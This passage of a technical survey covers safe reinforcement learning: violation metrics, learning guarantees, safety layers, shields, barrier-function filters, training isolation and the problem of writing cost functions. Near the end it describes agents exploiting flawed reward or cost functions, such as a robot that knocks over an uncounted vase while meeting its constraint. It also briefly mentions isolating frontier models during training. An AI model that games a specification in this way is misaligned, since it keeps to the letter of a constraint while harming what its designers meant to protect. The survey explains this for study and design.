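The simplest measure is the cost rate that Ray and colleagues recommend. A lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened, and unlike a total, it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. It is also easy to compare with the threshold. In Safety Gym, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average training episode stayed within the threshold. But the rate can hide a bad start if the run is long. If the delivery robot has ten collisions in its first hundred trips and none in the next 9,900,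 its rate falls from 0.1 per trip to 0.001. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also note that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

Theorists usually add up violations instead. If π_k is the policy in episode k and there are K episodes, the net violation is

Σ_k (J_c(π_k) − d),

in which a very safe episode cancels an unsafe one. The stricter version is

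Σ_k max(0, J_c(π_k) − d),

which counts only the excesses. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, drew attention to the difference. A small strict total guarantees a small net total, but not the other way round.

Suppose three delivery robots each train for 1,000 rounds under the usual limit of 0.05 collisions per trip. The steady robot has 0.05 collisions per trip in every round. The cycling robot follows the Lagrangian cycle from the previous section, with 0.2 in every fourth round and none in the others. The third robot has 0.2 in each of the first 250 rounds and none after that.

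| Robot | Collisions per trip over the run | Net violation | Violation without cancellation | Longest run of rounds over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycling | 0.05 | 0 | 37.5 | 1 |
| Unsafe at first | 0.05 | 0 | 37.5 | 250 |

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that an algorithm can score zero on the net measure while being unsafe in every second episode. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) adds that a self-driving car cannot make up for earlier crashes by driving too cautiously later.

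That is true of each crash, but it doesn't show that the strict measure is always better. All three robots have the same number of collisions, and a pedestrian hit by the steady robot is hurt as badly as one hit by the cycling robot. The strict measure matters more when harm grows faster than the number of incidents, or when the operator may stop training at any moment and keep the latest policy. The strict measure also leaves out all harm below the threshold, which the cost rate includes.

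Neither total shows how long a single violation lasts. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths along the edge of a forbidden circle. The paths have similar total costs, but one contains eight unsafe steps in a row and the other at most three. Eckel and colleagues consider the longer run more harmful, and also less informative because brief contacts show the agent where the boundary is. For each batch of training episodes, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of its episode, then average these shares over batches. A second version uses only the worst batches.

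In the hardest of their small navigation tasks, CPO and WCSAC, which limits conditional value at risk, had the same cost rate, with 11 percent of steps unsafe. On this measure, however, CPO scored 0.20 and WCSAC 0.50 in the last third of training. If anything, the comparison was unfair to CPO, because its score is the worst of ten episodes in each batch, and WCSAC's batches contained only one episode.

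A low score can also be misleading. A Lagrangian version of TRPO scored 0.19 because it had learned to take the shortest path, straight through the forbidden circle. Its final cost was 9, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues recognize this pattern and recommend reading their measure together with the cost curve. Ranking CPO and WCSAC by the cost of their final policies also reverses their order, since CPO's cost was 8.3, above the limit, and WCSAC's was almost zero.

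### Learning by assuming the best

Efroni and colleagues proved some of the first guarantees for an agent that knows neither the transition probabilities nor the costs. Their main algorithm keeps a set of all the constrained problems consistent with its data. Before each episode, it solves the most favourable one by linear programming and follows the resulting policy. The algorithm therefore treats an untried action as rewarding and harmless until it has evidence otherwise, so the agent tries it.

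The only safety assumption is that some feasible policy exists. Strict violation then grows at most in proportion to √K, where K is the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many episodes roughly doubles the bound. The same holds for regret, the return the agent loses compared with always following the best feasible policy. Average violation per episode shrinks towards zero, but the bound sets no fixed limit on the total.

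Suppose that only the collision rate of the short route is unknown to the delivery robot. After n crossings, its 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.36/√n on either side of the observed rate. For simplicity, assume the observed rate always equals the true rate of 0.2. An optimistic robot assumes the lowest rate in the interval and crosses as often as the limit would allow at that rate. It crosses on each of its first 82 trips, because until then the interval still includes rates below 0.05. A pessimistic robot assumes the highest rate in the interval, which is 1 at first, so it starts by crossing on one trip in twenty.

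| Trips | Collisions the limit allows | Optimistic robot's collisions | Pessimistic robot's collisions | Return the pessimistic robot loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 98 | 23 | 538 of 7,000 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 642 | 383 | 2,332 of 70,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,435 | 4,591 | 8,183 of 700,000 |

The optimistic robot's excess grows from 48 collisions to 142 and then 435, roughly tripling with each tenfold increase in trips, which is consistent with a √K rate. The pessimistic robot never violates the constraint, but it loses return, and that loss grows at a similar rate. It still has 23 collisions in its first thousand trips, because "zero violation" in this literature means that every policy's expected cost stays within the limit, and individual accidents can still happen.

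For the Lagrangian methods that engineers use, Efroni and colleagues bounded only the net violation and left open whether the strict violation could be bounded too. Müller and colleagues trace the difficulty to the oscillation described earlier rather than to a weakness in the proof. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, reached a strict bound of order √K with a method that is slow to compute. The 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient method with a strict bound. This method rewards the policy for staying random and pulls the multiplier towards zero, which damps the oscillation. In simple simulations, the strict violation grew more slowly than the number of episodes only when the damping was used.

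The tradeoff was a much weaker bound, of order K^0.93 for K episodes, so ten times as many episodes can bring 8.5 times the violation. Stradi and colleagues restored the √K rate with an efficient method. Their multiplier is zero when an optimistic estimate of the cost is within the limit and a large fixed value otherwise. To set that fixed value, the designer has to know by how much the safest policy meets the constraints, which is already some prior knowledge about safety.

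Work from October 2026 still permits constraint violations during learning when the agent starts without a safe policy. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the expected cost of each step separately, so a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another. However, it only bounds the total excess over these limits and does not rule it out. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) states that its guarantees "do not imply per-episode safety during learning".

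Other theorems cover only the policy learned at the end of training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that if this policy may exceed the limit slightly, learning it takes about as many episodes as learning without constraints. If it must not exceed the limit at all, the bound on the number of episodes rises by a factor of (H/ζ)², where H is the length of an episode and ζ measures how far below the limit the safest policy stays. For episodes of 100 steps and a ζ of 5, this factor is 400.

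### Zero violation with a known safe policy

No algorithm can guarantee zero violation during learning if the agent starts with no knowledge of which actions are safe. Suppose the robot has two routes and knows only that one causes 0.2 collisions per trip and the other causes none. However it chooses between them on its first trip, it must take one route with a probability of at least one half. If that route is the dangerous one, the first policy averages at least 0.1 collisions per trip, twice the limit. The robot can avoid this risk only if it already knows a safe option, such as staying in the depot.

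Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a safe baseline policy. Their example is a Mars rover that has a model of its own motion but not of which places are hazardous. The rover assumes the highest plausible cost and the highest plausible reward for every action. Both assumptions are necessary, because an agent that was also pessimistic about reward might never try anything new. In each round, the rover follows the baseline for a fixed time to gather data, then switches to the best policy that appears safe. This second phase gets longer every round. With high probability, every policy the rover runs meets the constraints. The regret grows as T^(3/4) over T steps, and the proof requires known transition probabilities.

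In 2021, Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, removed that requirement and improved the regret to order √K. Their agent knows a policy π_0 whose cost c_0 is strictly below the limit d. It proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate transitions, rewards and costs from all episodes so far.
2. Raise every cost estimate by an amount that shrinks as the agent gathers data about that action.
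3. If the raised estimate of π_0's own cost is not yet below (d + c_0)/2, run π_0 again.
4. Otherwise, find all policies whose raised cost is within d, and run the one with the highest optimistic return.

No policy in the whole run exceeds the limit, with a probability that the designer can set as close to 1 as they like. As the third step shows, the agent runs π_0 at the start only because someone has said it is safe. The agent's own estimates are still so uncertain that even π_0 fails the test.

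This stage can be very long. For margins up to 1, Liu and colleagues bound it by about H⁴S³A/(d − c_0)² episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and d − c_0 the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the bound. For a toy problem with 10 states, 4 actions, episodes of 20 steps and a margin of 1, the bound is 640 million episodes. The stage may actually be shorter, but in theory an agent can satisfy the zero-violation guarantee for an extremely long time by repeating what its designer already knew to be safe.

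If a strictly safe policy exists but nobody knows one, Liu and colleagues can guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant, however long the agent learns. Their second algorithm aims somewhat below the constraint limit and reduces this safety margin over time. But the total is net, so later caution may offset early violations, and the bound alone does not limit the number of unsafe episodes. For the same situation, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* divides learning more clearly into two phases. The agent first spends a limited number of episodes finding a safe policy, and may violate the constraints in each of them. With high probability, every policy it runs afterwards is safe.

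### Growing the safe region

The theorems of Liu and colleagues cover problems with finitely many states, where the agent learns about each action separately. A physical robot has a continuous range of speeds and positions and can't test them all. It can generalize from the ones it has tested to nearby ones only if cost varies smoothly.

Suppose the delivery robot may cross the square at any speed. The operator knows that 1 metre per second causes 0.01 collisions per crossing, and that each additional metre per second adds at most 0.04. If the limit is 0.05, every speed up to 2 metres per second is safe without testing. If the robot tries 2 and measures a rate of 0.02, it can extend the safe range to 2.75, then repeat the process at a higher speed. The method fails if the collision rate rises faster than assumed, for example because the wheels lose their grip abruptly at 2.4. It also cannot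 find safe speeds that lie beyond unsafe ones, so if the robot shakes and steers badly between 3 and 3.5, it never learns that 4 would be safe.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to whole policies. They call safe exploration without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", because no policy is certain to be safe if the environment might do anything. In their method, the designer supplies an approximate model of the robot's movements, a bound on the model's error, and at least one policy that is safe with a margin under every model within that bound.

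The algorithm then draws many possible models and looks for the policy with the best predicted return that meets a slightly tightened limit in all of them. A second constraint requires the policy to visit enough situations where the model's predictions are still uncertain. When no safe policy can meet this second constraint, the agent stops exploring. With high probability, every policy it has run was safe, and the last one is nearly as good as the best policy reachable from the starting ones through a continuous path of safe policies. The agent cannot reach better policies that are separated from the starting ones by unsafe policies.

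The proof can require a very large number of sampled models. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in practice, but the formal guarantee doesn't hold with fewer than the proof requires.

### What deep learning does in practice

Most deep reinforcement learning has none of these safeguards. In the 2019 Safety Gym experiments, the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO had about a quarter of PPO's cost rate over all of training, and CPO had about two thirds, so constraints reduced harm during learning, not only at the end. But some of the reduction came from agents that hardly did their task. One example is the Doggo robot trained with PPO-Lagrangian, whose cost rate was 22 percent of PPO's.

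Eckel and colleagues trained five constrained algorithms on four small navigation tasks. Episodes lasted up to 50 steps and the limit on total cost per episode was 5, so an agent that stayed at the limit over full-length episodes would have a cost rate of 0.1 per step. The cost rate was 0.1 or lower in only 4 of the 20 combinations of algorithm and task, and in several it was about twice as high. For the algorithms that learn only from fresh data, the longest violations came early in training, when the agents had learned least.

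Ray and colleagues write that standard model-free algorithms without stored experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them", a limit they thought better tuning would not remove. Such an algorithm has no model to predict collisions and discards its data after each update. Once it has become safe, its new data contain few collisions, so it has little data left for learning to avoid them. Ray and colleagues therefore considered methods with memory or a learned model especially promising.

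Storing and reusing past experience has not solved the problem by itself, and it can help an agent remember an accident only after the accident has happened. Three of the five algorithms that Eckel and colleagues tested reuse experience in this way. CPO, which does not, had the lowest cost rate on each of three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the hopping task, CPO was unsafe on 12 percent of steps, while two of the algorithms that reuse experience were unsafe on more than 70 percent. With three seeds per task, the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap that large is probably not due to chance.

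### Where a safe start comes from

An agent can also learn about danger in a laboratory or simulator, where unsafe actions do no real harm. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a "guide" in such a setting. The guide receives the cost signal but no task reward. It earns a bonus for moving to states unlike the present one, so it learns to explore widely within the cost limit. When the real task begins, the guide collects the first data, and a "student" learns the task from them. The student also imitates the guide while its own behaviour is unreliable. One guide can serve many students, just as a robot that has learned to move among pedestrians can deliver to any address.

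Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the laboratory is also safe in the real task if the actions are the same, the real limit is no stricter, and the laboratory reproduces everything that affects cost. The last condition is the hardest to meet, and the theorem no longer applies if, for example, real pedestrians step out more suddenly than simulated ones. The theorem also covers only the guide, and the student eventually has to act without the guide.

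In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) keep a safe policy available throughout learning. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent took the action and then switched to the safe policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the safe policy takes over. The agent practises new behaviour only in a learned model. Episodes in the model end as soon as the safe policy would have stepped in, and the agent then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what that policy would still earn. This gives the agent an incentive to find behaviour that is better than the safe policy and does not trigger it.

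Under assumptions about smoothness and the quality of the safe policy, Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent meets the limit in every episode with high probability, and that its regret per episode tends to zero. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car, starting from a policy made in a simulator. Averaged over five repetitions, the car's return roughly doubled and its cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The version used on the car estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, a method the proof does not cover.

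### Prior knowledge or the constraint

An agent that starts from a safe policy can become unsafe once it begins to change that policy, so prior knowledge alone does not keep it safe. Wendl and colleagues tested this almost directly on five simulated tasks. They gave SOOPER and three other algorithms the same cautious starting policy, trained under slightly wrong physics. Two of the others were ordinary constrained methods that an engineer would normally use to improve an existing policy. Only SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks.

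Vignola and colleagues compared their algorithm, which enforces the constraint in every sampled model, with a version that enforces it only in the average model. On two standard control tasks, the full algorithm met the limit in every episode, while the other version broke it on both tasks. In a test on a real race car, the corresponding simplification also led to higher constraint costs during training. If an agent checks a constraint only against its best guess, the constraint fails whenever that guess is too favourable, which is likely where the agent has little data.

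Prior knowledge therefore protects the agent more than the constraint does, but the agent still needs the constraint's threshold to use that knowledge beyond the first policy. The safe policy protects the agent while it knows nothing. After that, the agent has to compare a pessimistic estimate for each departure from that policy with the threshold. A penalty weight in the reward doesn't provide this threshold. The constrained optimization matters less, since SOOPER plans with an ordinary reward in its model and uses the threshold only to decide when the safe policy takes over.

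The knowledge also comes from earlier experience. Wendl and colleagues derived one of their starting policies from two million recorded steps, and Vignola and colleagues calibrated their race car's model on recorded drives. If such recordings include accidents, the harm involved in learning about them has already occurred. Learning this way is worthwhile when the accidents happened in a simulator or would have happened anyway. An operator who has no safe policy, no trustworthy model and no harmless place to practise cannot make exploration safe just by setting a limit, and should gather the necessary knowledge before deploying the robot.

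## Safety layers and shields that correct each action

Many methods besides SOOPER check every action before the agent takes it. The agent learns its task as usual, while a separate safety filter replaces any action it predicts is unsafe. The designer does not have to choose a penalty weight, because the filter changes the action rather than the reward.

### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a safety layer for machines such as robots and data-centre cooling systems. Sensors in these machines can measure the dangerous quantity directly, such as a temperature, and it must stay below a limit at every step. The actions are continuous, such as speeds or forces. (If there were only a few possible actions, a designer could train a classifier on past data and rule out the unsafe ones.)

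Let c(s) be the current value of the quantity and C its limit. The layer predicts the next value as

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a,

where a is a list of numbers, such as two speeds, and g(s) gives the effect of each of them on the quantity. A small neural network computes g from the state. The designer trains it in advance on records of single steps, which can come from any controller.

When the policy proposes an action u, the layer looks for the nearest action that it predicts to be safe:

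minimize ½‖a − u‖² subject to c(s) + g·a ≤ C.

If u already meets the limit, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the nearest safe action lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest way there is to subtract a multiple of g. Putting a = u − λg into c(s) + g·a = C gives

λ = (c(s) + g·u − C) / (g·g).

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. λ is a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer recalculates it for each action instead of adjusting it over many rounds of training.

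Suppose the delivery robot drives along a pavement, and the kerb runs diagonally across its path. The robot has moved 0.7 metres towards the kerb, and the limit is 1 metre. An action consists of a forward speed and a sideways speed, which the robot holds for half a second. Each metre per second of forward speed brings it 0.3 metres closer to the kerb, and each metre per second of sideways speed brings it 0.4 metres closer, so g = (0.3, 0.4). The policy proposes u = (1, 0.5), which would take the robot to 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.2 metres. The excess is 0.2 and g·g is 0.25, so λ = 0.8. The motors then receive

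a = (1, 0.5) − 0.8 × (0.3, 0.4) = (0.76, 0.18),

which takes the robot to exactly 1 metre.

When there are several limits, the layer calculates a λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This is correct if at most one limit matters at a time. In a corner, a correction that keeps the robot away from one wall could push it into another, although Dalal and colleagues had no trouble with corners in their tests.

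Dalal and colleagues tested their safety layer on four simulated tasks with ten seeds each. In two tasks, a ball had to follow a moving target without leaving a permitted region. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. Agents with the layer never broke a limit while learning. The team also trained agents without the layer, penalizing them near the walls, and tried six widths for the penalized zone. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. On the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

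However, these tests varied the width of the penalized zone but not the size of the penalty, so better tuning of the penalty might have helped. The count of zero violations also excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions used to train the network for each task, some of which could end in a violation. Dalal and colleagues expect gathering such data to be safer in a real plant, because a cautious backup controller takes over when a warning limit is reached.

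### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

A one-step prediction fails for machines that cannot stop quickly. If the delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop. A layer that predicts half a second ahead intervenes only when the robot is about 1 metre from the limit, which is too late.

Dalal and colleagues deal with this by setting the layer's limit a little inside the real one. That works if the margin is large enough for the robot's highest speed, but the robot then stays farther from the real limit than it needs to when it moves slowly. A better filter would identify the states from which the robot can still stay safe, which is the idea behind the supercritical states in the gas-turbine example.

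A shield does this calculation on a finite model of the environment. It first marks every unsafe state. It then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more such states. During learning, the agent may take only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

For example, suppose the robot can move 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and change its speed by at most 1 between steps. It is moving at speed 2, with two free cells before a crossing it must not enter. If it keeps its speed, it ends the step on the last free cell, so a one-step check permits this. But on the next step it has to move at least one cell, into the crossing. The shield therefore makes it slow to speed 1 now, so that it can stop in time.

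### Barrier functions and reachable sets

For continuous motion, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The value of h may fall quickly far from the edge but must stop falling at the edge itself. Because many machines respond linearly to their controls at any given moment, the filter can find the nearest permitted action by solving a small optimization problem.

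If h is the robot's distance to the crossing and α = 1, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second from half a metre away. But if it is moving at the maximum allowed speed 2 metres away, following this rule requires braking at 2 metres per second squared, twice what the robot can do. A valid barrier function has to account for this braking limit, such as h = distance − v²/2, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop from speed v.

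Finding such a function is hard for complicated machines. Reachability methods instead compute the largest region from which the machine can stay safe forever, much as a shield does with a finite model. Computing this region on a grid takes exponentially more work as the number of state variables grows. Predictive filters avoid computing the whole region by simulating, before each action, whether the machine could still reach safety afterwards.

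*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) combines the last two ideas with barrier functions in a method called PS2-RL. The designer proves that a simple controller can keep the machine inside a small region, such as a steady hover for a drone. A backup policy learns to bring the machine into this region from as many other states as possible. The filter permits only actions after which the backup policy can still bring the machine back to the region within a second or two. The backup policy needs no proof, because the filter simulates what the policy would do from each state.

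| Filter | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|
| Safety layer | Records of single steps, and a limit with enough margin to react in time |
| Shield | A finite model of everything the environment might do |
| Barrier-function filter | Equations of motion and a valid barrier function |
| Reachability filter | A model of the motion, and enough computing power to find the safe region |
| PS2-RL | Equations of motion, and a small region with a controller that provably stays inside it |

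All of them also need a definition of what is unsafe. Their guarantees hold only as far as the models are right.

### Filters and limits on average cost

A filter with a good model protects the agent starting with its first action, while a typical Lagrangian method reacts only after a violation. A filter also aims to prevent every violation, whereas a limit on expected cost restricts only the average cost.

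In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that constrained Markov decision processes can permit rare but catastrophic failures. They require the probability of failure to be exactly zero, and conclude that an agent need not lose any return in the long run by learning behind a safety filter. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the agent can still follow any safe policy. The filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so the agent cannot get more return than the best safe policy does. An algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment therefore finds the best safe policy behind the filter.

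The theorem assumes that the agent starts in the safe region and that the filter intervenes only when an action would take the agent out of the largest possible safe region. A more cautious filter can rule out the best safe policy. The theorem also does not cover how long learning takes. In tests on Safety-Gymnasium, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training, and final returns matched or exceeded those of agents without a filter.

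Their standard suits hazards that the machine can avoid with certainty, but it is too strict for many others. The delivery robot's short route causes a collision on one trip in five, so a perfect filter forbids it. The filter also forbids the long route if that route has even a one in a million chance of a collision. To let the robot leave the depot, the designer has to assume limits on what pedestrians can do, such as a maximum walking speed. The guarantee then covers only pedestrians who stay within those limits. An operator who can accept 0.05 collisions per trip has no direct way to set that limit in a perfect filter.

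Filters are therefore an alternative to limits on average cost, but they are still a form of constraint. A safety layer enforces a state-wise constraint, and Dalal and colleagues describe their problem as a special case of the constrained Markov decision process. Oh and colleagues describe theirs as a limiting case with a cost allowance of zero. Ray and colleagues did not tie their proposal to any algorithm, so an engineer can implement it with a filter. A filter can also help enforce a total budget if the designer first converts the budget into a limit for each action, as in the method for changing environments described earlier.

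### The choice of action space

The nearest safe action depends on how the designer measures distance between actions. Suppose the robot's sideways speed is measured in centimetres per second instead of metres per second, so the same proposal becomes (1, 50) and g becomes (0.3, 0.004). The layer's formula then gives about (0.33, 50), so the robot slows from 1 to 0.33 metres per second and keeps almost all its sideways speed. The corrections computed in the two units leave the robot at the same distance from the kerb, but they send it in different directions and may earn different rewards. A limit on expected cost does not depend on the units of the action.

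A barrier-function filter can also be unable to use controls that affect the dangerous quantity only indirectly. Yun and colleagues tested one on a simulated drone that must stay below a ceiling. Thrust changes the drone's vertical acceleration immediately, but rotation affects its height through a longer chain of effects, so the filter's condition contained only thrust. The filter kept the drone below the ceiling without being able to use rotation, and the drone followed its intended path poorly. PS2-RL could correct both thrust and rotation because it simulates the effect of each control over the next two seconds.

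### How a filter changes what the agent learns

A filter can map different actions to the same corrected action. In the kerb example, the layer turns both (1, 0.5) and (1.3, 0.9) into (0.76, 0.18). The agent earns the same reward for either, so the reward doesn't favour the one that needs less correction. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

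One way to train with a filter is to treat it as part of the environment, so that the agent learns only from the results of its proposals. A network called a critic estimates the return of each proposal, and the policy shifts towards proposals with higher estimates. A perfect critic gives equal estimates to unsafe proposals that the filter corrects to the same action, so the policy gets no signal to move back towards the safe actions, though an imperfect critic can provide one by accident.

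Alternatively, the designer can make the filter the last part of the policy and calculate how a change in the proposal would change the corrected action. In the kerb example, adding a small multiple of g to the proposal does not change the corrected action, so the calculated improvement in that direction is zero, however inaccurate the critic is.

Markgraf and colleagues tested both approaches on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With an algorithm that uses a deterministic policy, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on three of the four tasks. The two approaches gave the same result with a stochastic policy, as the researchers' theory predicted.

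The usual remedy is a penalty on the correction, w‖u − a‖². With w = 1, the penalty is 0.16 for the proposal (1, 0.5) and 0.81 for (1.3, 0.9), so the agent learns to propose milder actions. Markgraf and colleagues designed a version for filters inside the policy that uses a second critic to predict future penalties. With such remedies, deterministic policies with built-in filters did at least as well as those with the filter in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as long to train.

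The designer therefore has to choose a penalty weight again. On the pendulum, larger weights could reduce the return considerably. But a badly chosen weight is less dangerous here than in an ordinary penalized reward, because the filter blocks unsafe actions whatever the weight is.

Agents trained with a filter also come to depend on it. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from a drone trained with it, the drone broke the height limit in every episode. A drone trained without the filter and given it afterwards was always safe, but it followed its path 41 to 45 percent less accurately than one trained with the filter throughout. These results favor training the agent with the filter and keeping it on afterwards.

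### When no action is safe

If a strong push sends a robot towards a person, there may be no action that avoids contact. The nearest safe action then does not exist, and a filter that only looks for one has no answer. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a filter for this case. A network Q(s, a) predicts the worst harm that will follow if the robot takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible. Harm is positive in a violation and negative otherwise. For a proposed action u, the filter learns to minimize

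‖a − u‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a) + δ),

where δ is a safety margin. If some action is predicted to be safe, a large λ leads the filter to a safe action near u. If none is, the second term is positive for every action, and the filter chooses one with nearly the least predicted harm. An exact minimizer exceeds the least possible prediction by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between any two actions. For example, with D = 2 and λ = 1,000, the difference is at most 0.004.

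This λ is a fixed penalty weight inside the filter, and it can be too small. In a simple test, Zhang and colleagues reduced its maximum to a quarter of the usual value, and the share of safe runs fell from 100 percent to 0.01 percent. Doubling the maximum kept every run safe and reduced the return by less than 1 percent. As with a penalty on cost above a budget, the designer can mostly avoid this problem by choosing a large weight.

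The main test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay out of an area representing a person. With FAITH, the robot sometimes fell away from the person after a strong push instead of keeping its balance. It stayed out of the area in 85.5 percent of 4,096 runs, compared with 21.5 percent without a filter. A barrier-function filter based on a much simpler model of the robot achieved 84.5 percent and a higher return, so most of the safety gain came from having a filter at all. When every method failed, the robot intruded slightly less deeply on average with FAITH, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

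A limit on expected cost needs no special rule for moments when the agent cannot avoid harm. Training still favors less harmful actions, as long as the multiplier is positive and the cost increases with the severity of the harm.

### Tests against penalties in 2026

Yun and colleagues compared PS2-RL with penalties of 1 and 1,000 for every step outside the permitted region, and with two constrained algorithms that had a cost limit of zero. In one task, a vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre, but its target path swung 2.5 metres to either side. In the other, a drone's target path was a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above the ceiling. No safe policy could follow either path exactly. They ran each method with ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed. The table gives the typical distance from the target path (sideways distance for the vehicle) and the share of episodes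 without a violation.

| Method | Vehicle: error | Vehicle: safe | Drone: error | Drone: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| Barrier-function filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
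| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

PS2-RL with a learned backup policy was always safe and followed the drone's path much better than any other method. But the high penalty failed in only about ten of the drone's 10,000 episodes, and never by more than 4 millimetres. It also followed both paths more closely than the barrier-function filter did, and the drone's path more closely than PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup. A filter can therefore reduce performance more than a penalty does if it rules out too many safe actions.

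Yun and colleagues tried no penalty weight between 1 and 1,000, so the experiment does not show how well a carefully tuned penalty would do. PS2-RL also had exact equations of motion, which the penalized agents lacked. But the filter also keeps the agent safe during training, an advantage for safe exploration that the table does not measure.

Zhang and colleagues suggest why filters might do better. With a penalty or a multiplier, the same policy has to learn both the task and how to avoid harm. When an action increases both return and harm, the two goals require opposite changes to the policy. Adjusting the weight with a multiplier does not remove this conflict and can make training unstable. In FAITH, the filter learns to avoid harm while the policy learns from the task reward alone, so neither update undoes the other.

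On a driving task from Safety-Gymnasium, with three seeds, FAITH was safe in every test run and earned a high return. All the alternatives, including penalties and a multiplier method, had some violations. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy without the filter and added it later, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0. This drop supports their claim that the policy should learn with the filter, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of separating the two goals, because FAITH also differs from the alternatives in other ways.

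Even with this separation, the agent still gives up return on the task to stay safe, because the designer has decided in advance that safety comes first. This is appropriate when no violation is acceptable, but an operator who would accept slightly more risk for much more return needs a different filter or a limit on average cost.

FAITH does not provide safe exploration by itself either. Its harm predictor learns from stored experience that includes violations, and it has no formal guarantee, so it can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained FAITH in simulation before demonstrating it on a real humanoid. It can protect people after training, but training it from scratch on a real robot would expose them to the mistakes it learns from.

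### Isolation during training

Isolation can prevent harm without a cost function or a filter. A company can train a delivery robot in a closed yard, or a factory can put a barrier around a robot arm. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Isolation protects only what is outside the barrier, and only while the barrier holds. It also limits what the agent can learn, since a robot in an empty yard gets no experience of how pedestrians behave.

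## Who writes the cost function

Filters, penalties and constraints all depend on a description of what is unsafe, and the person who writes it can get it wrong. This is the main objection to constrained reinforcement learning from researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their users intend. Designers had already seen agents exploit reward functions that looked correct, and a constrained problem adds a cost function that can also be wrong. As Ray and colleagues put the objection in 2019, constrained reinforcement learning may be "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it".

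The objection is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer a penalty, because a designer who penalizes collisions also has to define a collision. It therefore counts against treating every feasible policy as safe, whichever method produced it. Ray and colleagues note that cost functions can express a vast range of constraints, and link this to the reward hypothesis described earlier. Because cost functions are so flexible, they can also go wrong in as many ways as reward functions.

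### Keeping to the letter of a constraint

In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, the robot has to avoid hazard zones, and the room also contains a vase. Hitting the vase has no cost, as Ray and colleagues state in their description of the task. A robot that stays out of the hazard zones but knocks the vase over in every episode therefore has a total cost of zero and satisfies any threshold. The result would be the same if a designer had forgotten about the vase.

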